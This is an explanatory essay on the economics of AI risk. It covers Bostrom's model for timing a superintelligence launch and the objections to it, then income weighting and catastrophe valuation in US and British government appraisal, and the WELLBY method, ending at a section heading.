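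Better medicine would strengthen the case for delay. Suppose people became confident that, even without superintelligence, the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years. About as many people would then die during a 50-year wait as would now die during a wait of just under 10 years, so a long delay could be the best choice. Critics object that Bostrom treats this as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is still decades away.

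#### Safety tests

The planner in the models so far knows the exact risk. Bostrom also models a planner who is uncertain about it, with the system's starting risk equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and it fails the test with a probability equal to its current risk.

The average risk is 50% at the start and falls to 40% by the first test. The planner's estimate then drops to 24% if the system passes and rises to 64% if it fails. One test therefore separates terrible systems from tolerable ones fairly well, but even several tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

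With tests, the planner uses the results to decide when to launch instead of picking a date in advance, launching earlier after a run of passes and later after a run of failures. Bostrom finds that this raises expected welfare, but adds that in practice tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

He also warns that a badly managed pause could be worse than none. It might push the work towards military projects or less careful countries, or turn into a permanent ban. Computing hardware might keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advances more abruptly when the pause ends. He most favors a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, because that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the leader is currently only a few months ahead.

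### Why the old and the sick would launch sooner

A single launch date can't suit everyone. Bostrom points out that people who are old or ill are more likely to die during a delay, and that people whose lives are going badly have less to lose if the launch fails. If they consider only their own interests, both groups should want an earlier date than young, healthy and comfortable people do.

Under Bostrom's formula, people with different life expectancies can prefer very different launch dates. Suppose Ruth has a life expectancy of 8 more years and Sam has 60, a successful launch would give each of them 1,400, and neither discounts the future. The risk from launching starts at 50% and falls by 10% of its level each year. Ruth would launch at any risk below 54%, so she would launch now. Sam would wait almost 13 years, until the risk is 13%, and by then Ruth would have only a one in five chance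 of being alive.

People also care about one another. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, and they might accept an earlier one for hers. Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out.

### Priority for the worse-off

Bostrom argues that prioritarianism shortens the delay before launch. If a planner gives extra weight to people who are badly off, and an early launch serves those people better, the best launch date is earlier. He makes this argument only in words and doesn't model differences between people in any of the paper's seven appendices, so he gives no estimate of the size of the effect.

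In the example, a planner who adds Ruth's and Sam's expected years with equal weight would launch after 2.9 years, at a 37% risk. If Ruth's years counted triple, the planner would launch after about six months, at a 48% risk.

The choice between launching now and never launching is easier to follow if success gives each of them 60 years, which leaves Sam with nothing to gain. Without a launch they have 8 + 60 = 68 years between them, and a successful launch gives them 120. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 68/120, or 43%. With triple weight on Ruth's years, it is

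1 − (3 · 8 + 60)/(3 · 60 + 60) = 1 − 84/240 = 65%.

At a 65% risk, Ruth's expected years rise from 8 to 21, and Sam's fall from 60 to 21. If each decided alone, Ruth would accept any risk up to 87%, and Sam would accept none.

Tripling Ruth's weight is only roughly prioritarian, because her years still count triple after the launch has made her as well off as Sam. The table also includes the ex ante and ex post versions of a proper prioritarian rule, both using a square root.

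| Rule | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 43% |
| Ruth's years count triple | 65% |
| Ex ante priority, applied to expected years | 53% |
| Ex post priority, applied to years actually lived | 32% |

Ex post priority makes the planner more cautious than a utilitarian. Under this rule, the worst-off people are those who die in a failed launch, which kills both Ruth and Sam. Raising Ruth from 8 years to 60 matters a great deal, but preventing both of them from ending up with zero years matters more. Bostrom's conclusion that priority speeds up the launch therefore holds if the planner gives priority to people whose prospects are poor today, but it can fail if priority goes to whoever fares worst in the end.

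#### Who counts as worse off

Ruth has fewer years ahead of her, but she may already have had a long life. Bostrom considers four ways in which length of life might affect how well off a person is:

- If people with fewer years left are worse off, old people get more weight and the launch comes sooner.
- If people who have lived fewer years so far are worse off, young people get more weight, which favours a later launch.
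- If people with shorter total lives are worse off, the launch probably comes sooner in rich countries. The young there can expect decades of medical progress, so their lives will probably be longer than those of people who are now about 80. In poor countries, high infant mortality makes the answer unclear.
- If a life is complete at about 70 and further years add little, old people have nearly everything they need, while the young could lose a great deal. The best launch is then much later.

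He rejects the second view with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. It seems wrong that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it just because he has lived fewer years so far.

He rejects the fourth because he thinks people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. Superintelligence is supposed to remove both. He also cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month out of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, but weaker evidence about how they would value an extra thousand years, because the researchers didn't ask about that.

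Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations, because their lives are shorter. The gap in remaining years is much smaller than the gap in life expectancy at birth, which can exceed 25 years. Without this gap, the younger populations of poor countries might complicate his argument, since young people can wait longer for superintelligence.

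### Objections and replies

#### Future people

Bostrom's model gives no weight to all the future generations that a failed launch would prevent from existing. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom finds this omission striking because Bostrom's earlier papers helped persuade many people that the far future matters enormously. He accuses Bostrom of giving himself deniability, since Bostrom can answer anyone who objects to the conclusions by saying that they merely follow from the person-affecting view.

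Bostrom has told critics that he doesn't think this view is correct all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view. He says that philosophers often work out what a position implies without endorsing it, and that real governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to treating all possible future people equally.

His critics respond that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction, and that many people alive today want humanity to continue. Even a modest concern for humanity's future changes the best launch date a lot. With a 50% starting risk, research that cuts it by 10% a year, and no discounting, launching in 9.4 years is best for existing people and gives them a life expectancy of about 910 years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for the sake of later generations, they could wait almost 20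 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 6%.

#### Benefits that don't reach everyone

The model gives every survivor the same long life. Suppose instead that only one person in ten received the treatment and everyone else still had 40 years. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, because the few people treated would gain so many years. The simple threshold would still be 77%, even though nine people in ten would face the risk and gain nothing.

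Bostrom accepts that citizens of the leading country or the developers themselves might benefit more than others, but he doesn't analyze that possibility. The omission matters most for his argument about priority. In the version where success gives people 60 years, if the treatment doesn't reach Ruth, the launch can't help either of them, and no weight on her years would justify any risk.

The model also assumes that failure kills everyone. Some critics fear a worse outcome, such as a small group using AI to dominate everyone else permanently, which would lower the acceptable risk. Bostrom notes that an AI with the wrong goals might instead leave some or all people alive, which would raise the acceptable risk.

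#### Consent

Haggstrom criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent, which a surgeon gets from a patient before operating but which nobody has sought from humanity. He thinks that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he proposes that a solid majority of the world's population should give informed consent before anyone launches superintelligence. He also doubts the model's assumptions about what people want. He thinks most people would refuse to accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000.

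If he is right about that, a planner who relies on the model would be overriding people's wishes for what the planner believes is their own good. Bostrom notes that people's stated preferences may differ from their narrow self-interest, because they disagree about the facts, care about others or misjudge what is good for them. This might explain a vote against launching, but it doesn't show that anyone would be entitled to ignore the vote. A majority vote wouldn't fully solve the problem either, since it could impose the risk on Sam.

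#### The 97% figure

In a footnote, Bostrom says the risk can represent the expected share of humanity that dies. In response, one critic described a deal that kills 97% of people for certain and gives the rest 1,400 years. Almost everybody would find this deal monstrous, yet in the simple model it is equivalent to a 97% chance that everyone dies. For anyone who cares about future generations, that gamble is even worse than the deal, because it might leave no survivors.

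Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that, given its assumptions, launching raises life expectancy up to a certain level of risk. It doesn't show that this level is acceptable, and it leaves out the diminishing value of extra years and differences between people, among other things. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. A lottery would also produce very unequal outcomes, which some egalitarians object to.

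The reply fairly describes what the arithmetic can prove, but Bostrom's wording encourages the other reading. The 97% figure appears in a table he titled "Acceptable AI-risk". He also wrote in his abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution shared in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". He does state in the paper that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, but Haggstrom fears that policymakers will use it as a guide anyway.

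A policymaker who did so would have little reason to choose 97% over the lower figures the same paper implies. With Bostrom's own 3% discount rate, doubled quality of life and diminishing value of extra years, launching now is better than never launching if the risk is below 61%. If success brings 60 years of life instead of 1,400, the threshold is 47%. Both thresholds assume that the planner cannot wait. If the planner can wait and research cuts the risk by 10% a year, a 50% risk justifies a delay of more than eight years.

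## Income weights in United States and British government appraisal

Bostrom counts years of life, so his planner never has to compare a rich person's dollar with a poor person's. Government economists have to make that comparison because they add up costs and benefits in money. The United States and Britain have each published a value of η for weighting these costs and benefits by income. The American value, from 2023, was 1.4, but the government withdrew its guidance in 2025. The British value is 1.3.

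Both values go into the utilitarian formula, (reference income / own income)^η. In the table, one person has half the reference income and the other has twice the reference income. The last column gives the loss to the richer person that exactly offsets a gain of 1 to the poorer one.

| η | Where it comes from | Weight at half the reference income | Weight at twice the reference income | Offsetting loss |
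|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Britain, for discounting | 2.00 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| 1.25 | Proposed for Britain in 2026 | 2.38 | 0.42 | 5.7 |
| 1.3 | Britain, for income weights | 2.46 | 0.41 | 6.1 |
| 1.4 | United States, 2023 | 2.64 | 0.38 | 7.0 |

Moving from 1.3 to 1.4 changes these weights by only about 7%. The difference is larger for very poor people. Someone with a tenth of the reference income gets a weight of 20 at 1.3 and 25 at 1.4. Whether a government uses weights at all matters much more than the choice between 1.3 and 1.4.

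### The American circular

Since 1993, an order by President Clinton has required American agencies to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations, as Robinson describes in *Guidance Is Not Enough*. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, oversees this work and issues instructions for it, called Circular A-4. Under the version of 17 September 2003, agencies add up costs and benefits in unweighted dollars and separately describe which groups gain and lose.

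OMB proposed a revision of Circular A-4 in April 2023 and, after public comment and outside review, published the final version on 9 November, replacing the 2003 circular (OMB 2023). Agencies could now add an analysis with income weights, and OMB recommended calculating the weights with an elasticity of marginal utility of 1.4, the value Prest and colleagues applied to carbon emissions. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, OMB also kept the draft's advice to take a global perspective when deciding whose gains and losses to include.

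The new rules applied to proposed regulations from 1 March 2024 and to the remaining final regulations only from 1 January 2025. That same month, President Trump ordered OMB's director to revoke the 2023 circular and bring back the 2003 version (White House, 2025). Robinson dates the withdrawal to January, when Trump gave the order, while other accounts date it to February, when OMB carried it out. In April 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) restored the 1992 version of the circular on federal spending programmes.

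Susan Dudley, who ran OMB's regulatory office under President George W. Bush, defended the withdrawal. In E&E News' *Trump's 10-for-1 regs order jettisons rulemaking revamp*, she said the 2023 changes had "politicized regulatory analysis" and abandoned principles that several administrations had accepted. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, objected that the 2023 text had gone through public comment and peer review, while the Trump administration repealed it without either, which the group thought might leave the administration's regulations open to legal challenge. Both arguments are about how governments should change their guidance, not whether a dollar is worth more to a poor person, or how much more.

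Agencies still use one value of a statistical life for everybody, so the unweighted rule now in force keeps the hidden weight on deaths that Bressler and Heal pointed out.

The analysis itself may also matter less than it used to, and the choice of η can't affect a decision if the agency skips the analysis. The January order's "ten-for-one" rule requires an agency to identify ten existing regulations for repeal for each new one. Shapiro (2025), in *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, reports that the administration has also formally told agencies to ignore cost-benefit analysis in certain circumstances. He expects future presidents who favour regulation to see little reason to require it either.

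### The British Green Book

British departments must follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, last updated on 5 February 2026, when they propose significant public spending, and should also use it for regulations. To find a group's weight, an official first adjusts household incomes for the number of adults and children, since the same income goes further for one person than for four. The official then divides the national median income by the group's median income and raises the result to the power of 1.3.

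Suppose a scheme gives £10 million to households on half the median income and costs households on twice the median £20 million. Its unweighted result is a net loss of £10 million. Weighting raises the benefit to £24.6 million and reduces the cost to £8.1 million, giving a net gain of £16.5 million. HM Treasury requires officials to show the unweighted result next to the weighted one, and leaves decision makers to judge between them.

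Weights are optional, so the formula's existence does not show how often departments apply it. HM Treasury wants the effort spent on distributional analysis to match the size of the effects. Officials can describe small effects in words and report larger ones as unweighted sums of money. They must estimate effects on welfare only when redistribution is an aim of the proposal or the effects are highly significant, so most proposals can go ahead without weights.

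Weighting whole groups can also understate the need within them. For example, a town might have a third of its households at half the national median income, a third at the median and a third at one and a half times the median. The town's median equals the national one, so it gets a weight of 1, but its households' individual weights average 1.35 because the poorest third have a weight of 2.46.

Britain uses a second value of η to compare people living at different times. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) sets η at 1.0 and puts expected growth in consumption at 2% a year. Multiplying these gives a "wealth effect" of 2%, which officials add to the discount rate because future people will probably be richer. Under the wealth effect, a pound for a future person who is twice as rich counts as 50p, compared with 41p if both people are alive today.

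*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the Treasury dated 30 June 2026, recommended 1.25 for both purposes. Freeman and Groom accept that inequality between people differs from inequality between dates, but defend the single value as a simplification that avoids leaving officials with an unexplained gap between two values. HM Treasury was free to accept or reject this advice, and has published a formal response on its page for the review. For someone on half the median income, the change would lower the weight by only 3%.

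### Where the values come from

Freeman and Groom compare several ways of estimating η, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value. The methods use evidence from very different kinds of behaviour.

#### Risk and saving

People who value an extra dollar much less when they are rich should be reluctant to gamble. Given an even chance of gaining half their income or losing some share of it, someone with an η of 1 would accept if the possible loss was below a third of income, and someone with an η of 2 only if it was below a quarter. Economists can therefore estimate η from how much insurance people buy. British data on insurance other than health and life cover give an estimate of 2.19, and some laboratory experiments give considerably higher ones.

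η can also be estimated from how people save. When interest rates are high, people have a reason to spend less now and more later, but those with a high η dislike uneven consumption and respond less. If the real interest rate exceeds people's rate of impatience by 3 percentage points and their consumption grows by 2% a year, η is 3/2 = 1.5. Applied to British data, this method gives an η of 1.58.

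Insurance and savings decisions involve comparing situations in one's own life, while an income weight compares different people. The estimates carry over only if a pound matters as much to a poor person as it would to a rich person whose income had fallen to the same level. Unfavourable terms, lack of cash and misunderstanding also affect what insurance people buy, which is one reason Freeman and Groom rely little on the estimate of 2.19 in their recommendation.

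#### Reported life satisfaction

Researchers can also estimate η by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives and measuring how quickly satisfaction levels off as income rises. A British household survey gives an η of 1.32, very close to the official weight of 1.3, though the margin of error includes 1. The WELLBY, which values policies in points of life satisfaction, relies on the same kind of data.

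This method comes closest to measuring what an income weight depends on, but it assumes that a step from 4 to 5 on the satisfaction scale represents the same gain in wellbeing as a step from 8 to 9. If people near the top need a larger improvement before they report another point, reported satisfaction will level off faster than wellbeing as income rises, and the estimate of η will be too high.

#### Taxes as equal sacrifice

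A third method starts from the tax schedule and assumes that the government designed it so that everyone gives up the same amount of wellbeing. If income is y and tax is T, then

u(y) − u(y − T) = k,

where k is the same for all taxpayers. A person who earns slightly more must pay just enough extra tax to keep k constant, which leads to

η = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − average tax rate).

If someone pays 21% of their income in tax, and 30% on the last pound, the implied η is 1.51. Estimates from the actual British tax schedule are 1.52 for recent years and about 1.57 for 1949 to 2010. A flat tax gives an η of 1 because the marginal and average rates are the same.

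The result depends on the assumption of equal sacrifice, which tax data cannot test separately. If the government cut the marginal rate in the example from 30% to 25% without changing the average rate, η would fall to 1.22, even though nobody's need for money had changed. Governments consider revenue, avoidance and elections as well as fairness when they set taxes. If they use the resulting η to justify redistribution, they assume that existing taxes already redistribute by the right amount.

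Tax schedules may also reflect a belief that badly off people deserve priority. If so, an estimate of η based on them also includes α, the extra weight on gains in wellbeing for people who have little of it. An analyst who uses that estimate and then adds a positive α would count that priority twice.

#### Weights from the cost of redistribution

The economist Nathaniel Hendren infers weights from taxes in another way, using what it costs to move money between income groups when people change how much they earn in response. Suppose that giving low earners another $1 costs the government $1.20, because some of them work less, and that taking another $1 from high earners raises only $0.60, because they respond by earning less. Giving low earners $1 then requires taking $2 from high earners, so a low earner's dollar gets twice the weight of a high earner's.

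His estimates for the United States give a poor person's dollar about one and a half to two times the weight of a rich person's. If the rich person has ten times the income, this corresponds to an η of about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with the official 1.3 or 1.4.

One way to interpret such weights is to assume that the government has chosen the best possible taxes, in which case the weights show how much it values each group. But this is circular in the same way as equal sacrifice, because it assumes that current policy is right. Hendren interprets the weights more modestly, as the cost of redistributing through taxes, so a regulation that redistributes at a lower cost is an improvement. This avoids the circularity but doesn't settle how much redistribution there should be.

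#### Asking experts

In a 2018 survey of economists, the mean recommendation for η was 1.35, but the median and the most common answer were both 1. A later survey of philosophers points to 1.25. Freeman and Groom's survey had a median of 1 overall and 1.4 among experts. Preferred values in the comments ranged from about 0.8 to 1.5. One respondent called the number "rather arbitrary" and wanted to leave it at 1, partly to keep the discounting formula simple.

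Experts know the published estimates and the official values, so their answers are not independent evidence. One respondent to the 2026 survey defended the Treasury's rate of pure time preference, the rate for discounting future wellbeing merely because it is in the future, on the grounds that it matched the median of the 2018 survey. When officials cite experts who cite other experts, agreement can persist without new reasons for it.

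#### From estimates to one number

| Method | Value of η | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 2.19 | Caution about one's own losses also measures differences between people |
| Saving | 1.58 | Willingness to shift spending over time measures the same thing |
| Life satisfaction | 1.32 | Each point on the scale means the same amount of wellbeing |
| Tax schedule, equal sacrifice | 1.52 to 1.57 | Taxes impose the same loss of wellbeing on everyone |
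| Cost of redistribution | about 0.2 to 0.3, for a tenfold income gap | Taxes are the alternative way to redistribute |
| Expert surveys | 1 to 1.4 | Experts have good independent judgement |

Pooling the British estimates from behaviour and life satisfaction gives 1.53, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.44 to 1.61. Pooling them in a way that allows the true value to differ between methods gives 1.59, with an interval from 1.36 to 1.83. Both intervals lie above the official 1.3. Groom helped produce these pooled estimates, but he and Freeman recommend a lower value, 1.25, because several of the inputs concern private decisions about risk and saving. They present this value as a judgement that draws on all the evidence, and no single method produces it.

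They also suggest testing a value of η by considering how much money could be lost in a transfer from one person to another with half the income before the transfer stopped being worthwhile. The limit is 50% with η at 1, 58% at 1.25, 65% at 1.5 and 75% at 2. Someone who finds a 75% loss unacceptable has a reason to choose an η below 2. But this is a moral judgement about redistribution, which measurements of wellbeing alone can't settle.

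### Should redistribution be left to taxes?

The main objection to income weights is that taxes and benefits redistribute income more efficiently than regulation does, so regulators should choose the rules with the largest unweighted gain.

Regulation that favors people with lower incomes can discourage work just as redistributive taxes do, so applying income weights to regulation doesn't avoid that problem. Suppose a rule is worth $2,000 a year to people who earn $20,000 and nothing to people who earn $40,000. Someone who moves from the lower income to the higher one loses $2,000, just as they would under an extra 10% tax on the additional $20,000. The rule discourages work as much as the tax would, and it may also distort the regulated industry.

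High weights can also allow very wasteful transfers to pass a cost-benefit test. With η at 1.4 and a tenfold difference in income, a regulation that takes $20 from a rich person to give a poor person $1 would pass. In the tax example above, giving the poor person the same dollar would cost the rich person only $2, so a government that could use either should prefer the tax.

The reply is that the government may never use taxes to compensate the people who lose, as the $800 levy illustrated. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* adds that many federal agencies could feasibly use weights, and presents weights as a remedy for bias against people with low incomes.

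The division of labour also fails if officials apply the unweighted test to taxes themselves, because regulators leave redistribution to the tax system and nobody would then be responsible for it. A payment from rich to poor has no net benefit in unweighted dollars, and any administrative cost makes it a net loss. In 2025, Trump's order reinstated an agreement between the Treasury Department and OMB that brings tax regulations under OMB's review. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, 2026) presents an argument by Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center that the analysis OMB requires gives no useful guidance on many such rules.

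Together, these arguments support weights when compensation is unlikely, but they don't support the official values without a further check. Before approving a regulation because of its weighted benefits, officials should ask whether a realistic tax change would help the same people at lower cost.

#### When the loss is extinction

The objection applies fairly well to spending money to prevent extinction, because the people who lose are taxpayers, and the government can compensate them by lowering their other taxes or raising their benefits. Permitting a dangerous AI is different because the loss is death, so any compensation has to come before it.

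In the earlier example, a fifth of the country's people consume $150,000 a year and the rest consume $30,000. Suppose a company wants to launch an AI that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone and would earn each rich person $6,000 and the poor nothing. At the values of life used earlier, the risk costs each rich person $2,700 and each poor person $540. There are four poor people for each rich one, so each rich person could pay four poor people $540 each and still be $1,140 better off after accounting for their own risk. If these payments are made, the launch benefits the rich and leaves the poor no worse off, judged before the outcome is known, so the government needs no weights. If they aren't made, the launch still passes an unweighted test but fails a weighted one with η at 1.3.

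At a risk of 1 in 100, the same calculation gives a payment of $54,000 to each poor person. Each rich person would have to gain at least $486,000 from the AI, more than three times their annual consumption, to cover those payments and the risk to their own life. The true figure is probably higher, because the VSL applies to small risks. As the risk grows, the gainers eventually can't afford to compensate everybody, and there may be no amount that would compensate people facing certain death.

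Much of the world's population also lives outside the tax system of whichever country launches the AI. Taxes therefore cannot compensate the losers when the risk is large, or when it falls on foreigners whom nobody will pay. Income weights are only a partial substitute. They make a launch harder to justify by giving less weight to profits that go to rich people, but they do not compensate the people who would die.

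### Catastrophes in the official rules

Under the 2003 American circular, agencies put a money value on effects where they can and describe the others. If they can't put a money value on an important benefit, they should calculate how large it would need to be to justify the cost. They must also formally analyze uncertainty for rules with economic effects above $1 billion a year. These instructions could cover an AI catastrophe, since an agency can report how much a rule would have to reduce the risk to justify its cost.

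Agencies have discretion over when an effect is too uncertain to value in money. In January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing certain air pollutants (Mondaq, *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math*, 2026). The agency said its earlier figures were less certain than they had appeared, and that it would keep estimating emission cuts while it looked for other methods. Researchers know far more about deaths from air pollution than about deaths from AI, so an agency that applied the same standard to AI would leave the main benefit of a safety rule out of its monetary total.

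Britain's equivalent of the break-even calculation is the "switching value", the point at which a change in one assumption makes a proposal no longer worthwhile. HM Treasury also tells officials to consider "tail risks", rare outcomes with extreme costs, and gives a pandemic as its example. It warns that ordinary ranges often leave these risks out.

HM Treasury defines a central estimate as the most likely value. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, the most likely number of deaths is zero, and so is an estimate high enough to cover 90% of outcomes. The risk affects the result only if officials multiply each outcome by its probability, which the guidance permits but doesn't always require. The standard period for appraising a regulation is also only ten years, so an appraisal wouldn't count the benefit of preventing a catastrophe in year 15 unless HM Treasury agreed to a longer period.

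British guidance also allows for catastrophe in its standard 3.5% discount rate. One percentage point covers unpredictable disruptions and the tendency of benefits to rise and fall with national income, which reduces the value of a benefit 30 years away by about a quarter. This fixed allowance makes sense for a railway that a disaster might destroy, but it can't reflect that an AI safety programme might make the disaster itself less likely.

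Freeman and Groom would replace it with discount rates of 3% for ordinary projects and 1.5% for projects that insure society against severe downturns, such as pandemic preparations or measures against the largest terrorist attacks. The second rate is lower because a pound is worth more when a disaster has made people poor. The table uses their proposals to compare the value of a life saved in 30 years with that of a life saved today. It assumes that the money value of health rises by 2% a year, which they consider an acceptable default.

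| Rule | Value relative to a life saved today |
|---|---|
| Present guidance, health rate of 1.5% | 0.64 |
| Proposed rate for ordinary projects | 0.75 |
| Proposed rate for insurance projects | 1.16 |

AI safety measures would not always qualify for the insurance rate. A vaccine reserve for an AI-assisted pandemic provides its benefits when society is in trouble, so the reasoning behind that rate applies well. A measure that stops AI from killing everyone leaves people with their normal incomes, or higher ones if AI has brought rapid growth, and an extra pound is then worth no more than usual. For the largest and most complex projects, Freeman and Groom think officials should analyse welfare effects explicitly instead of relying on a standard discount rate. Projects to reduce extinction risk seem to belong in this group, and the growth models of Jones and of Growiec and Prettner are examples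 of such an analysis.

No well-known official appraisal of an AI rule in either country puts a money value on catastrophe, though the method would be simple. Suppose a British rule costs £1 billion and officials value each prevented death at £2 million. Under the Green Book, they count only Britain's residents, who number about 69 million. Without weights, the rule breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 1 in 139,000. With η at 1.3 and the same value for every life, the break-even reduction is 1 in 341,000 if people on twice the median income pay, and 1 in 56,000 if people on half the median pay.

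The choice of who pays therefore changes the required reduction by a factor of six, while replacing 1.3 with 1.25 or 1.4 changes it by no more than about 7%. Officials would still have to decide whether the rule achieves any of these reductions, and neither government's guidance on weights can help them do that.

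## Life satisfaction as a measure of welfare and a British survey of public weights

The break-even figures for a British AI rule count only deaths. An AI system could also do serious harm without killing anyone, for example by putting millions of people out of work, and much of that harm has no price. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* (2021) sets out how officials can value such effects. They should first use any value the government has already agreed, such as its values for health and crime. If there isn't one, they should use a market price or infer one from people's behaviour, such as the time and money they spend travelling to a free park. If none of these works, they can measure how much the outcome changes people's life satisfaction. If they still cannot value an effect, they describe it in the appraisal.

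### From satisfaction to pounds

British surveys ask people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0, "not at all", to 10, "completely". A one-point change for one person for one year is one WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year. Officials estimate a policy's effect by comparing the scores of people it reached with those of similar people it didn't, ideally in a randomised trial. If a trial finds a gain of 0.2 points that lasts two years, each participant gains 0.4 WELLBYs. HM Treasury values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, so the gain is worth £5,200 per participant.

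The £13,000 is the midpoint between a low estimate of £10,000 and a high one of £16,000, as the OECD explains in *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom*. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021) gives the reasoning behind both estimates.

The low estimate starts from the QALY, which the government valued at £70,158 in 2019 prices. People without health problems report a satisfaction of about 8, and the discussion paper assumes that living at a score of 1 is no better than being dead. A year of healthy life is then worth 8 − 1 = 7 points, so one point for one year is worth £70,158 / 7 = £10,023.

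The high estimate comes from an experiment in which 282 people each made ten choices designed to show how much income matters to their satisfaction. Satisfaction rose by 1.96 times the change in the natural logarithm of household income. On an income of £31,000, an extra £310 therefore adds about 0.02 points, or roughly £16,000 a point.

Evidence from Swedish lottery winners would give a much higher value. For them, the figure corresponding to 1.96 is only 0.35 to 0.50. At 0.35, a point is worth around £80,000, more than a year of healthy life, because the less satisfaction people get from money, the more money they need to make up for a lost point. The discussion paper objects that the lottery study covers the long-run effects of very large wins, whereas appraisal depends on what people would give up now. But the paper also required its chosen method to agree roughly with existing government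 values, so the £13,000 isn't independent evidence that the government's value of a QALY is right. A separate study of noticeable income losses does give some support, at £10,246 a point.

HM Treasury has kept the 2021 figure of £13,000. The Green Book of February 2026 refers officials to the separate wellbeing guidance for the latest value. Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), part of the official record of Parliament, shows that an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, in June 2026 whether she planned to update that guidance, and she announced no change. Inflation alone raises £13,000 to about £16,600 in 2025 prices, using the economy-wide price index that CIH, a British housing body, tabulates. When officials update the value of a QALY, they also adjust for real income. Doing the same here would have made little difference at first, because ONS (2025), the national statistics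 office, estimated that output per head was 1% lower at the end of 2023 than four years earlier.

### A disaster that kills nobody

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an AI system disrupts the British economy so badly that 10 million people lose one point of life satisfaction for five years. Nobody dies. The expected loss is

(1/1,000) × 10,000,000 × 1 × 5 = 50,000 WELLBYs,

or £650 million in 2019 prices, before any discounting. The low and high values of a WELLBY give £500 million and £800 million. A rule that halved the chance of the disaster would be worth £325 million, so it would fail a cost-benefit test if it cost £400 million. At the high value it would just break even.

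A one-point drop in life satisfaction is a large loss. In HM Treasury's guidance, being unemployed lowers satisfaction by 0.46 points beyond the effect of the lost income, and sewage flooding inside a home lowers it by 0.51. An analyst could use such figures to estimate the damage from an AI disaster, but nobody can test the effects of one in a trial, so the one-point and five-year figures are both guesses.

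Even for floods, the estimated harm depends on the method. In research that the water company Anglian Water commissioned on its customers, the WELLBY method valued the harm from sewage flooding inside a home at £145,220 per property, while asking customers what they would pay to avoid it gave £101,500. For sewage outside the home, the figures were £16,375 and £7,200. HM Treasury suggests that the gap may arise because the satisfaction scores came from people who had been flooded, while the payment surveys asked about a hypothetical risk.

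The WELLBY method adds up life satisfaction points without regard to who loses them. The result would be the same if 50 million people each lost a fifth of a point, or if every victim were already miserable. HM Treasury, in one worked example, multiplies a low earner's extra pay by an income weight of 2.4 but adds the improvement in satisfaction at an unweighted £13,000 a point. In a social welfare function, adding points without weights amounts to setting α, the aversion to inequality in wellbeing, to zero.

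The analyst could add the disaster victims' lost income only if the one-point fall in satisfaction did not already include its effect. Adding lost QALYs would usually count the same suffering twice.

### Where death falls on the scale

A score of 0 means "not at all satisfied", which is different from being dead. To count deaths in WELLBYs, an analyst has to pick a neutral point, the score at which living is neither better nor worse than dying. A year of life then counts as the person's score minus the neutral point. The last column below compares the invented disaster, if it happens, with the deaths of people who would each have lived 40 more years at a score of 8.

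| Neutral point | WELLBYs in a year at 8 | WELLBYs in a year at 4 | Deaths as bad as the disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 | 156,000 |
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 179,000 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 208,000 |

A higher neutral point makes death less bad, so more deaths are needed to match the harm of the disaster. There is little evidence on where the point lies. A small British study put it at about 2. The discussion paper argues for 1, partly because far more people report a score of 2 or less than take their own lives. This is a weak argument, since unhappy people may expect their lives to improve, or may stay alive for their families.

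The choice matters less for extinction. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all 69 million British residents die, each losing 40 years at a score of 7.5, the expected loss is about 18 million WELLBYs with a neutral point of 1 and 15 million with a neutral point of 2. Either figure is at least 300 times the loss from the non-fatal disaster.

More troublingly, an unhappy person's life counts for less than half as much as a happy person's in the table. If the neutral point is 2, saving someone whose score would stay at 1 lowers the total. A government could avoid this by giving every death the same value and using WELLBYs only for people who survive, but it would then need to keep the value of a death consistent with the value of a WELLBY. At £13,000 a point, a healthy year is worth £91,000, about 30% more than the QALY value used to derive the low estimate.

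### Losses that satisfaction may not register

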